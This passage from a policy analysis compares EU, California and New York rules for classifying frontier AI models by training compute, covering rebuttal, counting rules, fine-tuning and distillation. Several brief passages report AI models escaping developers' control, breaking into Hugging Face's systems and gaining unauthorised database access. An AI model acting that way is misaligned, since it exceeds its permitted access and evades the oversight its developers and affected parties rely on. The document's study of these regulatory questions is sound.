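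According to the guidelines, a provider contesting the presumption must show that its model does not or will not have high-impact capabilities. The provider carries the burden of proof, and its arguments must manifestly call the presumption into question. The main evidence is benchmark results. If the model doesn't exist yet, the provider can submit forecasts, for example by extrapolating from smaller models. The Commission strongly advises adding any other information relevant to the model's capabilities, such as its architecture, its number of parameters and training examples, how the provider selected and processed the data, and which tools the model is expected to use.

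The Commission does not exempt a model from the systemic-risk category because it has safeguards. If a provider argues that its filters will block dangerous requests, the Commission answers that the model still poses the risk and that the filters are part of the provider's work to mitigate it. This is sensible, since otherwise a company could use its safeguards to escape the duty to maintain them.

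The Commission also considers how far the model's compute exceeds the threshold. A company has a good case if it uses 1.3 × 10^25 FLOP to train a model for several smaller European languages and expects benchmark scores far below those of the leading models. The case gets stronger as the leading models improve, because the Commission compares the model with the most advanced ones at the time of notification. A company that uses 4 × 10^26 FLOP would need to explain why that much training would not produce a more capable model.

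The Commission decides whether to accept the provider's arguments. Before rejecting them, it must send the provider a draft of the decision and hear its response. The provider may also see the file, except for other parties' business secrets. The Commission gives reasons whether it accepts or rejects the arguments. Article 52 sets no deadline for the decision, and the provider must comply with the duties for systemic-risk models until the Commission answers.

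If the Commission accepts the arguments, the extra duties end when it informs the provider. The provider must notify again if the facts change substantially, for instance if further training makes the model much better than forecast. The Commission can then reverse its decision. It can also designate the same model later under Annex XIII. If the Commission rejects the arguments, the model stays classified as a systemic-risk model, and the provider's remaining option is to ask the EU courts to annul the decision.

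The Act has a separate procedure for a provider to request a reassessment after the Commission has designated its model under Annex XIII. The provider must wait at least six months after the designation, and the request must give "objective, detailed and new reasons" that have arisen since the designation. The Commission must take the request into account but doesn't have to reassess the model. If it does reassess the model and upholds the designation, the provider must wait at least six months after that decision before making another request.

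Article 52(5) gives the right to request a reassessment only to providers of designated models. A provider whose model entered the class by crossing the compute threshold has no express right to one, even if the model turns out far weaker than planned or falls years behind. The Commission could presumably still agree to reassess the model, but Article 52 does not require it to. This gap is odd because most models will enter the class through the compute presumption, which is also more likely than designation to include models that do not belong there.

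The word "exceptionally" may also become hard to justify, because it is based on the assumption that nearly every model above 10^25 FLOP is among the most advanced. As more companies pass that threshold and the leading ones move far beyond it, good rebuttals should become common, and the Commission will have to either accept them routinely or raise the threshold.

### Use of the powers so far

The Commission's pages on the scientific panel, last updated in November 2026, record no designation, successful rebuttal or qualified alert. The panel is new, and the Commission has been using other powers. The AI Office made its first formal information requests on 24 August 2026, three weeks after enforcement began, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. On 9 October the panel held a special meeting about incidents in which developers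 lost control of models. It then contributed questions to the AI Office's requests to OpenAI and Anthropic, according to the European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*. The AI Office asked both companies about every case in which a model had breached containment, including whether the breach affected the EU and what they had changed as a result. At the panel's meeting on 23 November, the AI Office also briefed members on its "first enforcement actions" under the Act.

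More precise criteria do not seem close, since the Commission's internal list for 2026 de-prioritised them, as Bertuzzi reported in *EU Commission sets out priorities for AI Act implementation* (2026). The Commission can still designate models under the current Annex, but providers below the threshold have little basis for judging whether it will designate their models.

The public should eventually be able to see which models the EU classifies as having systemic risk, because Article 52(6) requires the Commission to publish an up-to-date list of them, subject to the protection of trade secrets.

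### Discretion or a fixed line

SB 53 and the amended RAISE Act have no procedure for designating a model or rebutting its classification. Officials in California and New York can't extend the law to a model below the compute threshold, and a developer can't exempt a model above it by showing that the model is weak. The developer can dispute the compute count or whether the model is a foundation model, but the law applies once those facts are settled.

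The case for the EU's design is that any compute threshold will misclassify some models. Better training methods produce strong models with less compute, and a developer that knows the threshold can plan a training run to finish just below it. Designation lets the regulator add these models one at a time, and rebuttal lets providers seek to remove weak models that are above the threshold. If an American legislature finds that its law missed a dangerous model, it has to pass another law, which may take a year or more and will then apply to everyone.

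The case for the American design is that a developer can work out which duties will apply before it spends any money. It needs one estimate of compute and, for the fuller duties, last year's revenue. Under Annex XIII, a small company with a popular model can't know whether it will be designated, and the answer may depend on how many people download the model. A decision about one named company also invites lobbying, and because most of the likely candidates are American or Chinese, foreign governments may treat a designation as trade policy. They would have less reason to object to a fixed threshold. The rights to a hearing, to reasons and to judicial review limit arbitrary decisions in the EU, but a company still can't know in advance what the Commission will decide.

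The value of discretion in classifying models depends on the duties that follow. SB 53 mostly requires large developers to publish and follow their own plans, so wrongly including a weak model creates some paperwork for its developer. The EU's duties to evaluate models and mitigate risks are heavier, which makes an exemption more valuable. Missing a dangerous model is a serious error under either system. The EU has an advantage here in principle, because the Commission could act against a model below the threshold within months. It has not yet done so, and for now developers in Europe can predict their status much as developers in California can, by counting training operations.

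## What counts towards the compute thresholds

The laws don't all count the same rounds of training towards their compute thresholds. Once it is clear which rounds count, adding up the operations is simple arithmetic. A current model typically goes through one very large training run and then several further rounds, some of which use text written by another model or take place at a different company.

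### The clauses and the origin of 10^26

Under Article 51(2) of the EU's AI Act, a general-purpose AI model is presumed to have high-impact capabilities when "the cumulative amount of computation used for its training" is greater than 10^25 floating-point operations. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) reproduce this wording.

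All four American texts set the threshold at 10^26 operations. Under the State of California's *California Senate Bill 53* (2025), a frontier model is a foundation model whose training took "greater than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations". The State of California's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act* (2024) (SB 1047) used the same phrase and added a cost test. New York's amended RAISE Act copies the clause in SB 53. The RAISE Act's 2025 wording, in the New York State Senate's print, referred to "computational operations" and gave integer and floating-point operations as examples.

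The American threshold comes from President Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI, which required companies to report training runs above 10^26 operations to the federal government. This threshold was meant to apply until the Commerce Department set its own technical conditions. The order also set a lower threshold of 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequences, but none of these state laws includes one. President Trump rescinded the order in January 2025, eight months before Newsom signed SB 53. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* reports that a federal export-control rule, the AI Diffusion Framework, also used 10^26 to identify "controlled models".

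The European Commission also uses compute to decide whether a model is general-purpose. Its guidelines generally treat a model as general-purpose if it took more than 10^23 FLOP to train and can generate text or speech, or turn text into images or video. An earlier working paper proposed 10^22, according to Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025). This threshold is only indicative. For example, a speech-transcription model trained with 10^24 FLOP exceeds it but isn't general-purpose if transcription is all it does well.

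### Estimating the total

The rule of thumb for a language model's training compute is 6 × P × D, where P is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. Processing one token takes about two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition. Working out how to adjust the parameters afterwards takes about four more, for a total of six. The European Commission gives this formula for dense models, which use all their parameters for every token. Many large models use only some of their parameters for each token, and for those P should be the number of active parameters.

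Training a model with 400 billion active parameters on 15 trillion tokens takes 6 × (4 × 10^11) × (1.5 × 10^13) = 3.6 × 10^25 operations. That is 3.6 times the EU threshold and 36% of the threshold in California and New York. The example is close to Meta's Llama 3.1-405B, which Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI training, puts at 3.8 × 10^25 operations.

The developer can check this figure against its hardware records by multiplying the number of chips by the seconds they ran, their peak speed and the share of that speed they achieved. The Commission's guidelines use a peak of 989 trillion operations per second for Nvidia's H100 chip. If 16,000 H100s run for 66 days at 40% of that speed, the result is again 3.6 × 10^25 operations.

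The developer then adds reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts many problems, a program or another model scores the attempts, and training makes the successful kinds more likely. If this stage takes 7 × 10^25 operations, the total rises to 1.06 × 10^26, and the model also exceeds the 10^26 threshold in California and New York. The original run supplied only about a third of that compute, so the model would fall below this threshold if only that run counted. The 6PD formula is a poor fit for reinforcement learning because much of the compute goes into generating attempts, so a developer would normally rely on hardware records for that stage.

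The Commission accepts an estimate if, in the provider's best judgement, it is accurate to within 30% of the reported figure. For this total, the true value could therefore be anywhere from 7.4 × 10^25 to 1.4 × 10^26. That whole range is above the EU threshold, but it extends both below and above the American threshold of 10^26. The California and New York laws don't specify how to estimate compute or how much error is acceptable.

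### Which computation goes in

The table compares the types of computation that a developer might have to add up. "Not mentioned" means the text leaves the question to interpretation.

| Computation spent on | EU, under the guidelines | SB 53 and RAISE Act, 2026 wording | SB 1047 and RAISE Act, 2025 wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| The original training run | Counted | Counted | Counted |
| The developer's later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning | Counted | Counted | Not mentioned, though SB 1047 had a separate test for fine-tuning |
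| Generating synthetic training data | Counted unless the data are public | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |
| Failed experiments | Left out if only people learned from them | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |
| Evaluations and red-teaming | Left out | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |
| Training the larger model behind a distilled one | Left out | Not mentioned | Not mentioned, though RAISE had a separate test for distillation |

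Fine-tuning, in the second row, means training an existing model further, usually on a smaller and more specialised dataset. The EU count is broad because Recital 111 extends it to activities "intended to enhance the capabilities of the model prior to deployment". The Commission counts every operation equally, including those done in the shorter, less precise number formats that let chips calculate faster.

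Counting the compute used to generate synthetic data can put a model over the EU threshold. The training run of the open-weight model with 70 billion parameters took 6.3 × 10^24 operations, which is below the threshold. Suppose that 5 trillion of its 15 trillion training tokens came from a model with 400 billion parameters, and that the developer kept only one in ten of the tokens the larger model generated. Under the guidelines, the developer must also count the compute used to generate the discarded tokens. The larger model generated 50 trillion tokens in all, at about two operations per parameter for each token, which adds 4 × 10^25 operations. The total is about 4.6 × 10^25, more than four times the threshold.

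If the developer puts the synthetic data online, however, it apparently need not count the compute used to generate them. The Commission reasons that public synthetic text may be indistinguishable from other public text. That makes sense for a company that later scrapes the data without knowing where they came from, but much less for the company that generated them. The exemption as written doesn't distinguish between the two.

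SB 53 has no provision on synthetic data. A regulator could argue that generating such data is part of "computing for the original training run", although the phrase more naturally means the training itself. The law lists what the count "shall include" but does not make the list exhaustive, which leaves room for this argument.

The EU excludes failed experiments whose only benefit is what people learn from them. A company could use more compute on abandoned experiments than on the final run and leave all of it out. But it must count the compute that produced any weights it reuses, such as when it stops a run halfway and later starts another from the saved weights. The guidelines also exclude the training of reward models, which score a model's attempts during reinforcement learning. The first RAISE Act limited its cost calculation to "the final training run" but didn't limit its count of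 operations this way.

### When coverage starts

The total can grow for months, so it also matters when duties begin. They began earliest under SB 1047, which required a developer to have a written safety protocol, cybersecurity protections and a way to shut the model down before starting initial training. The first RAISE Act applied latest, because it defined a large developer as someone who "has trained" a frontier model, and its main duties concerned deployment.

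SB 53 and the amended RAISE Act define a frontier developer as a person who "has trained, or initiated the training of, a frontier model" and who "has used, or intends to use" enough computing power to exceed 10^26 operations. A company that starts a training run in January and plans to use 2 × 10^26 operations is therefore a frontier developer in January, even if the run won't pass 10^26 until spring.

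A company's intention should be easy to establish for a single very large run, because it has to reserve the chips in advance, but harder to establish for later stages of training. In the worked example, a developer that planned the reinforcement learning from the beginning always intended to use 1.06 × 10^26 operations, so the law covered it from the first day. If the developer instead planned only the original run and added reinforcement learning after seeing the results, the law covered it only months later, even though the model was identical. Internal budgets and cloud contracts would be the best evidence of what the developer planned. A company that abandons its run at 4 × 10^25 operations no longer intends to use the rest, so it seems to stop meeting the definition.

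The drafting is also slightly awkward, because a frontier model is one that "was trained" with more than 10^26 operations, which isn't yet true of a model halfway through its run. The word "initiated" makes sense only if "frontier model" includes models that will qualify once trained. The duty to report critical safety incidents applies to frontier models, so if an unfinished model evades its developer's control and someone gets hurt, the developer could argue that it didn't have a frontier model yet. A court would probably reject that argument, because the legislature chose to cover developers during training.

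The European Commission dates a model's lifecycle from the start of the large pre-training run, and a provider of a systemic-risk model must assess and mitigate risks throughout that lifecycle. It is less clear whether this duty applies if the company never releases the model. The EU's exclusion for research and prototyping could cover such a model, but the Commission treats some internal use as placing a model on the market, for example when the model is used in processes essential for providing a product or service to third parties. California's SB 53 explicitly extends to risks from a developer's own storage and use of a frontier model.

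*You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* (Andrš, 2026) warns companies not to assume that models they keep in-house are out of scope. The warning followed a July 2026 incident in which OpenAI's models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. According to OpenAI's technical report, which Andrš quotes, an internal research model had "the broadest confirmed role".

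### Fine-tuning another company's model

The AI Act doesn't specify when someone who modifies another company's general-purpose model becomes the provider of a new one. The Commission says this happens only if the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. Its indicative test is whether the modification used more than a third of the original model's training compute.

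A third of the 3.6 × 10^25 operations used to train the model is 1.2 × 10^25. If another company downloaded the weights and did the reinforcement learning itself, using 7 × 10^25 operations, it would become the provider of a new systemic-risk model and would have to notify the Commission. A company that used 10^24 operations to adapt the model to legal work would not.

If a modifier doesn't know the original model's compute and can't estimate it, the Commission instead uses a third of the relevant threshold, which is about 3.3 × 10^24 operations for a systemic-risk model and 3.3 × 10^22 for any other general-purpose model. A company that uses 5 × 10^24 operations to modify the model above is therefore below the cutoff if it knows or can estimate the original compute, and above it if it can't.

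The test is relative because training on the same additional data takes more computation for a larger model. A fixed number would cover minor changes to large models but not major changes to small ones. The test applies only when someone other than the original provider modifies the model. When the original provider continues training its own model, the Commission adds the computation to the existing total and treats the result as the same model.

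DLA Piper, a law firm, objects that a model can change significantly with far less compute than the one-third threshold. It reports having seen institutions rapidly change what open-weight models could do by fine-tuning them on fairly small data sets. This is a strong objection to measuring modification by compute, since the number of operations doesn't indicate how the new data change the model's behavior. For example, fine-tuning that removes a model's refusals can take very little compute.

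The Commission has two partial answers. First, the one-third test is only indicative, so a smaller modification can still qualify if it significantly changes the model. Second, the Commission says those who heavily modify a model should have duties because the original provider can't reasonably foresee the resulting change in risk. This implies that the original provider can foresee the effects of lighter modifications and should include them in its own risk assessment. That is reasonable for the removal of safeguards, which any provider of an open-weight model should expect, but less convincing for specialised training on data the provider doesn't have. The Commission acknowledges that few modifications currently reach the one-third threshold and describes the test as mainly forward-looking.

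It can also be unclear who the modifier is, because many companies let customers fine-tune a model through an online service without giving them the weights. The guidelines suggest that control over the weights may be an important factor in such cases. According to CADE's *European Commission clarifies obligations for general-purpose AI models under AI Act*, the AI Office has since published questions and answers under which obligations may also depend on operational control of the resulting system.

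Under SB 1047's fixed threshold, anyone who fine-tuned a covered model with at least 3 × 10^25 operations, at a cost of more than $10 million, would have created a new covered model and become its developer. That amount of compute is about 30% of the total for a base model trained with just over 10^26 operations, close to the EU's one-third, but only 3% for one trained with 10^27. Unless a state agency changed the threshold, it would have covered relatively smaller modifications as models grew.

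SB 1047 left the original developer largely responsible for "covered model derivatives". The developer had to take reasonable care that these didn't pose an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Derivatives included unmodified copies, copies combined with other software, and copies changed after training in ways unrelated to fine-tuning. They also included copies fine-tuned with no more than 3 × 10^25 operations, but only if the fine-tuning cost more than $10 million.

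Read literally, that condition left a gap for cheap fine-tuned copies. A copy that cost $50,000 to make was too cheap for the fine-tuning provision, and the provision on other changes excluded fine-tuning. It would have been a derivative only if it met another part of the definition, for instance because someone had combined it with other software. The drafters can hardly have wanted this, because cheap fine-tuning is the easiest way to strip the safeguards from an open-weight model. A court might have read the cost condition more loosely, but the bill was vetoed, so no court will have to interpret it.

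### Distilled models

Distillation is a harder case for compute thresholds because a small model can acquire much of a large model's ability without most of the computation. For example, a student model with 8 billion parameters might be trained on 10 trillion tokens, 2 trillion of them generated by a teacher model with 400 billion active parameters. Training the student would take 4.8 × 10^23 operations and generating the teacher's text would take 1.6 × 10^24, for a total of about 2.1 × 10^24. That total, which excludes the teacher's own training, is about a fifth of the EU threshold, even if the teacher took 1.06 × 10^26 operations to train.

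The annex to the EU guidelines does not count the compute used to train a teacher model towards the total for a student model distilled from it. DLA Piper writes that distilled versions must take into account the operations used to create the original model, which contradicts the annex's counting rule. But another passage in the guidelines lists distillation among the techniques that make it hard to say where one model ends and another begins, and treats a provider's later development of a model as part of the same lifecycle. If a provider distils its own systemic-risk model, the student might therefore not be treated as a separate model with lighter obligations.

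The two passages are easiest to reconcile if the result depends on who distills the model. A provider's own small version would then have the same status as the large one, while a model distilled by another company would be classified by its own compute count. But the guidelines don't draw that distinction, and the annex applies its exclusion whether or not the parent model "coincides with the concerned model". The guidelines aren't binding, so the Court of Justice would ultimately decide.

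New York's 2025 wording explicitly counted a distilled model as a frontier model if the distillation cost more than $5 million and the larger model exceeded both 10^26 operations and $100 million in cost. It defined "knowledge distillation" as any supervised learning technique that used a larger model, or its output, to train a smaller one "with similar or equivalent capabilities".

That definition was open to dispute because it didn't specify how similar the student had to be to its teacher. A student might match its teacher at mathematics and programming but know far less about everything else. The word "supervised" also seemed to exclude reinforcement learning in which the larger model only grades the smaller one's attempts.

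The distillation clause affected fewer companies than it seemed to, because the first version of the RAISE Act imposed duties only on "large developers", those that had spent more than $100 million in total on training frontier models. A start-up that spent $6 million distilling a rival's model would have made a frontier model but would have had no duties. The clause mainly affected big laboratories that distilled their own models into smaller products.

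The 2026 amendment removed New York's separate provision for distilled models. Under the current text on the New York State Senate's page, as in California, a student model trained from scratch on a teacher model's outputs meets the threshold only if its own training uses more than 10^26 operations. It is less clear whether the same applies to a student made by cutting parts out of the teacher and retraining the rest. That process looks like a modification of an existing model, so the teacher's compute may count.

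### A start-up and an open-weight frontier model

California's SB 53 counts the computing power used for the original training run and for later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and "other material modifications the developer applies to a preceding foundation model". New York's law has the same sentence. Neither law makes clear whether the preceding model has to be the developer's own.

On a broad reading, a start-up becomes a frontier developer if it downloads an open-weight model trained with 2 × 10^26 operations and fine-tunes it on medical records using another 10^23 operations. The total includes "the original training run" without any requirement that the start-up performed it, and a preceding foundation model can be anyone's. The start-up has therefore trained a model with a total of just over 2 × 10^26 operations. On this reading, it must publish a transparency report before releasing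 the model and tell the state about critical safety incidents.

On a narrow reading, the start-up is not a frontier developer. The definition requires that "the person has used, or intends to use" the threshold amount of computing power, and the start-up has used a thousandth of it. One could argue more broadly that the start-up uses the original computation by building on it, but that stretches the meaning of "used".

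The narrow reading also fits the purpose of the law better. California's legislators wrote in their findings that they wanted to avoid "burdening smaller companies behind the frontier". A legislative analysis of the bill reproduces a statement that the bill applies only to companies that have trained a model with 10^26 operations, and that these companies spend hundreds of millions of dollars on training. The broad reading would also have strange results. A retailer with $2 billion in revenue that fine-tuned the same model to answer customers' questions would be a large frontier developer, and would have to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk.

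The narrow reading is therefore better, but it leaves a gap. Suppose one company releases an open-weight model trained with 8 × 10^25 operations, and an unrelated company adds 5 × 10^25 of reinforcement learning. Training the finished model took 1.3 × 10^26 operations in total, but neither company used 10^26, so neither is a frontier developer. The EU's one-third test would easily cover the second company. If splitting training between companies becomes common, California and New York will have to choose between accepting this gap and imposing the burdens of the broad reading.

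### How many models are above each line

Epoch AI has identified 33 publicly disclosed models that it estimates took at least 10^25 operations to train, in a list that runs to about mid-2025. Another 22 probably fall below that threshold, but Epoch can't rule them out. On the list, only xAI's Grok-3 (4.6 × 10^26) and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 (1.5 × 10^26) have numerical estimates above 10^26. Epoch labels the Claude Opus 4 estimate speculative because the true figure could be as low as 5 × 10^25. Several other models, including OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, have no numerical estimate.

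These counts are minimums for late 2026, because developers have released many models since the counts were made. They are also uncertain for the models they include, because Epoch often infers compute from benchmark scores when a developer hasn't published enough detail. When Epoch tested this method on models with known compute, the estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average, with a 90% range from 1.1 to 5.0. For Qwen-2.5 72B, the estimate was 1.5 × 10^25 and the true figure was 7.9 × 10^24, so the method wrongly placed the model above the EU threshold. Estimating compute may be getting harder for outsiders, because developers of the most capable systems increasingly withhold parameter counts and data-set sizes, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026).

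Projections show the number of models above each threshold growing quickly. In May 2025, Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* projected about 30 notable models above 10^26 by the start of 2027, with about 10 in its conservative scenario and 80 in its aggressive one, and a median of more than 200 for 2030. For the EU's lower threshold, *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* forecast between 103 and 306 models by the end of 2028.

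For its median projection, Epoch assumed that the number of notable models would grow by 18% a year. Stanford HAI found that developers released fewer of them in 2025 than in 2024, which suggests the projection may be too high. However, Epoch counts a base model and its post-trained versions as one model, whereas SB 53 requires a new transparency report for each "substantially modified version" that a developer deploys, so developers could have to publish more reports than there are models in Epoch's projection.

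Only twelve developers made the 33 models on Epoch's list, and OpenAI, Google and Anthropic made more than half of them.

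## Whether training compute tracks danger, and how the number can be changed

A threshold of 10^25 or 10^26 operations makes sense only if models above it tend to be more dangerous than models below it. Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, argue that compute is currently the most suitable measure for identifying general-purpose models that deserve regulators' attention. Hooker (2024), in *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy*, argues that the thresholds are shortsighted and likely to fail, because the relationship between compute and risk is uncertain and changes quickly. Heim and Koessler also call compute a "very crude proxy" for risk, so the disagreement is about whether a crude proxy is good enough for this purpose.

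### The argument for compute

The case for compute rests on four claims:

1. More training compute lowers a model's loss, which measures how far its predictions are from the data.
2. A model with lower loss is usually more capable.
3. A more capable model can do more harm.
4. A developer can estimate compute before training starts, and outsiders can check the figure.

The link between compute and loss is the best established. Researchers have measured it many times and call the resulting curves scaling laws. The link between loss and capability is looser. On some tasks larger models did worse than smaller ones, at least for a while, and some abilities seem to appear suddenly as models grow.

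Heim and Koessler give two reasons for expecting more capable models to be more harmful. People can misuse them for more dangerous purposes, and also use them more widely and rely on them more, so any failure matters more. Heim and Koessler concede that better models may fail less often, and that nobody has the data to say which effect is larger.

Compute can be a mediocre predictor of risk even if each step between them is a fairly strong relationship. Suppose, purely for illustration, that compute and loss, loss and capability, and capability and risk each have a correlation of 0.8. In the simplest statistical model, where each factor affects only the next, the correlation between compute and risk is 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 0.51. Compute would then account for only about a quarter of the variation in risk.

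Heim and Koessler also argue that compute is hard to manipulate. A developer that uses less training compute gets a weaker model, but it could lower the model's score on a particular benchmark without making the model much less capable.

### How much compute an ability requires

Better methods let developers reach the same ability with less compute, so the ability that a fixed threshold corresponds to rises over time. One widely used estimate is that algorithms for language models became 22,000 times more efficient in ten years, or about 2.7 times a year on average. If that pace continued, an ability that took 10^26 operations in October 2023, when President Biden's executive order introduced that figure, would take about 5 × 10^24 three years later, which is half the EU threshold.

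*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) gives reason to doubt that the pace is so even. Its experiments on small models found far smaller gains, about 8-fold at the performance of a modern model trained with 10^15 operations. It attributes this to scale, because the advantage of newer designs over older ones grows with compute. At 2023 levels of compute, the switch from the LSTM, an older type of network, to the transformer accounts for 72% of the improvement on a logarithmic scale. Most of the rest comes from a better balance between model size and amount of data.

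Developers had made both changes before any legislature chose a compute threshold, so the average of 2.7 may overstate how fast the thresholds are becoming outdated now. Heim and Koessler expect any weakening of the link between compute and risk to be gradual. But if a few breakthroughs produced most of the past gains, which an average would not show, a threshold might work well for years and then become badly wrong soon after someone finds a better design.

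That study covers only the main training run. Hooker writes that much recent progress has other sources, including cleaner data, training on the outputs of stronger models, and access to tools and search. On one public leaderboard, the best scores of models with at most 13 billion parameters rose from about 39% to 77% in two years. Hooker also lists small models that easily beat much larger ones, such as Aya 23 8B, which has 4.5% as many parameters as BLOOM 176B but outperforms it.

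These comparisons are weaker evidence against compute thresholds than they seem, because they compare models by parameter count, while the legal thresholds are set in operations. Under the 6 × P × D rule, training a model with 8 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens takes 7.2 × 10^23 operations, while training one with 176 billion parameters on 400 billion tokens takes only 4.2 × 10^23. A small model can therefore outperform a large one partly because its developer used more compute to train it.

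A better example is DeepSeek-V3, on which the Chinese company DeepSeek built its reasoning model R1 in January 2025. DeepSeek-V3 competed with the best American systems of the time. DeepSeek disclosed 37 billion active parameters and 14.8 trillion training tokens, which gives about 3.3 × 10^24 operations for the main run. That is a third of the EU threshold and about 3% of the American one, so the model would have fallen below both unless later training added a great deal of compute.

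Efficiency gains also make models just below a threshold stronger each year. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) puts results from different tests on a common scale and measures both this rise in capability for a fixed amount of compute and the fall in compute needed for a fixed capability. Both trends make a fixed threshold less protective against a given dangerous ability. But at any one time, developers with the same methods generally get better models by using more compute, so the threshold can remain a fair guide to which models are the most advanced.

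### Reasoning at run time

A training count also leaves out inference compute, the compute used when people run a model. A reasoning model works through many intermediate steps before it answers, and a user can have it make a hundred attempts and keep the best. Both 2024 works cite an estimate that improvements after the main training run can raise performance as much as a 5- to 20-fold increase in training compute. At the upper end, a model trained with 5 × 10^24 operations would perform like one trained with 10^26.

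According to *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025), a GPT-4-level model given 100,000 times the usual inference compute might not be able to make good use of most of it, because performance levels off until researchers find ways to keep improving it. But the paper also reproduces results from the ARC Prize, a reasoning competition, in which performance kept improving over a 10,000-fold increase in inference compute. It concludes that inference scaling threatens to break the whole approach of governing by training-compute thresholds.

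Legislatures could try to count both kinds of compute. *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (2025) proposes a weighted sum of their logarithms:

score = a × log(training compute) + b × log(inference compute)

If *a* is 1 and *b* is 0.5, a 100-fold increase in inference compute raises the score as much as a 10-fold increase in training compute. A model trained with 2 × 10^25 operations would then score as high as one trained with 2 × 10^26 if its users ran it with 100 times as much inference compute. These values of *a* and *b* are only illustrative, and choosing real ones would be difficult. A larger problem is that the developer doesn't control how long other people run the model, especially if they have downloaded its weights. The same model could therefore be above the threshold for one customer and below it for another.

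*Beyond Training*, published in September 2026, compares the existing threshold regimes and finds that none of them attaches a duty to inference. It still describes training thresholds as useful for a first screening.

The EU, California and New York all count the compute used for the reinforcement learning that teaches a model to reason, so their totals capture part of the shift towards reasoning models. Heim and Koessler had advised against counting any training after the main run, partly because it usually added only about 1% to the compute. In the largest case they knew of, apart from a small robotics model, it added at most about 14%. They gave that advice before reasoning models became common, and the legislators' broader count has turned out to be the better choice.

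### Specialised models and the veto of SB 1047

Governor Newsom vetoed SB 1047, California's first attempt at such a law, largely because he doubted that a model's size tracks its danger. In his *SB 1047 Veto Message* (2024), he asked whether regulation should depend on the cost and number of computations behind a model or on the system's actual risks. He warned that a law aimed only at the largest and most expensive models could give the public "a false sense of security", because smaller, specialised models might "emerge as equally or even more dangerous".

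Biology provides the clearest support for this. Models of genetic and protein sequences use much less compute than chatbots, which is why the 2023 executive order gave them a lower reporting threshold of 10^23 operations. Hooker reports that one such model, xTrimoPGLM, used about six times that amount. That is still only about 6% of the EU's threshold and 0.6% of California's.

The same example suggests that a lower threshold for biological models is not a simple remedy. Hooker notes that the models near or above that threshold didn't appear to pose a markedly different risk from earlier ones, so it wasn't a good guide to danger either. It was also easy to avoid, because it covered only models trained primarily on biological sequences. A developer could keep such data just under half of the total and face only the general threshold.

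Newsom's objection was sound, but SB 53, which he signed a year later, doesn't address it. The law keeps the threshold of 10^26 and covers only foundation models, which by definition have general uses. Even if the legislature lowered the threshold to 10^22, a model that could only design proteins would remain outside the law. The two bills differ mainly in the burden they place on companies above the threshold.

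Compute also doesn't measure what a developer does to make a model safe. In Hooker's example, the law would treat two models with the same training compute alike, even if only one had safety training. The harm from either model also depends on things outside it. Heim and Koessler mention how many people want to misuse it, whether AI helps attackers more than defenders, and how well society can absorb an attack.

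Events since 2024 have strengthened the claim that greater capability brings more potential for harm. Singer and colleagues (2026), in *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report on implementing SB 53, write that once-hypothetical risks are now documented. Models have found and exploited unknown software vulnerabilities and gained unauthorised access to outside databases. In 2024, Hooker could fairly describe the 10^26 threshold as precautionary, since no deployed model had reached it. At least one has since, and the danger is less speculative. It is harder to tell how closely these incidents track training compute, because the leading developers seldom publish how much they use.

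### Whether outsiders can check the figure

Developers can estimate how much compute a large training run will use before it starts, so the law can impose duties that apply during training, such as protecting the weights from theft.

Verification is harder. Heim and Koessler propose that companies renting out computing power confirm how much a customer used, which they can do without seeing the customer's data or model design. One Nvidia A100 chip running at its peak speed for a week performs about 1.9 × 10^20 operations, so a provider that knows the number of chips and the length of the run can at least calculate a maximum. This works much less well when a developer owns its data centre, because the only records are its own. Hooker points out that training spread over computers with many owners might be impossible to trace.

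Hooker also complained that the laws didn't specify what to count. The Commission's 2025 guidelines now do much of this for the EU, but the American laws still don't specify whether several kinds of computation count. A company close to the 10^26 threshold therefore has some room to choose a favourable counting method, and an outsider who suspects this usually has only a rough estimate to check the company's figure against.

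### A first filter

Heim and Koessler's main reply to these objections is that compute should be used only to choose which models to examine. They recommend using it as an "initial filter" that triggers notification, testing and risk assessment. The test results should then determine which safeguards the developer needs. They compare this with American environmental regulation, in which officials first check whether a contaminant's concentration exceeds a set level and do a fuller assessment only if it does.

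This is a good reply to the complaint that many large models are harmless, since the developer of a harmless model caught by the filter only has to do some testing and paperwork. It is a much weaker reply to the concern that the filter could miss a dangerous model, because nobody would then be required to examine it. Heim and Koessler expect other laws to address part of that problem. They also want the strictness of the duties to match the quality of the measure, so a crude threshold should trigger only light or provisional duties, and a developer should be able to drop precautions that turn out to be unnecessary.

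After the veto, Newsom asked a group of experts for advice, and their report, *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (June 2025), took a similar position. Its chapter on thresholds distinguishes four things that a law could measure: properties of the developer, such as its number of employees; the costs of development, including compute; properties of the model, such as test results; and the model's impact, such as its number of commercial users. The report recommends choosing, by default, the measure that fits the law's purpose, such as dangerous capabilities for a law against misuse or impact for a law about widespread disruption.

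Practical constraints still favour compute. The report considers when a quantity becomes known, how hard it is to measure and whether outsiders can verify it. It notes that an earlier AI policy in New York let companies decide for themselves whether they were covered, and many concluded they weren't. Tests of dangerous capabilities are promising but lack agreed methods, and the developer of a downloadable model may not know how many people use it.

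The report concludes that lawmakers should not use compute alone, and that if they use it at all, it may work best as a first filter. It lists the familiar weaknesses and adds distillation, synthetic data and the shift to inference. The experts strengthened this criticism after publishing a draft in March. Commenters on the draft disagreed about how far to go, but all acknowledged that compute thresholds have significant flaws.

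The laws follow this advice to different degrees:

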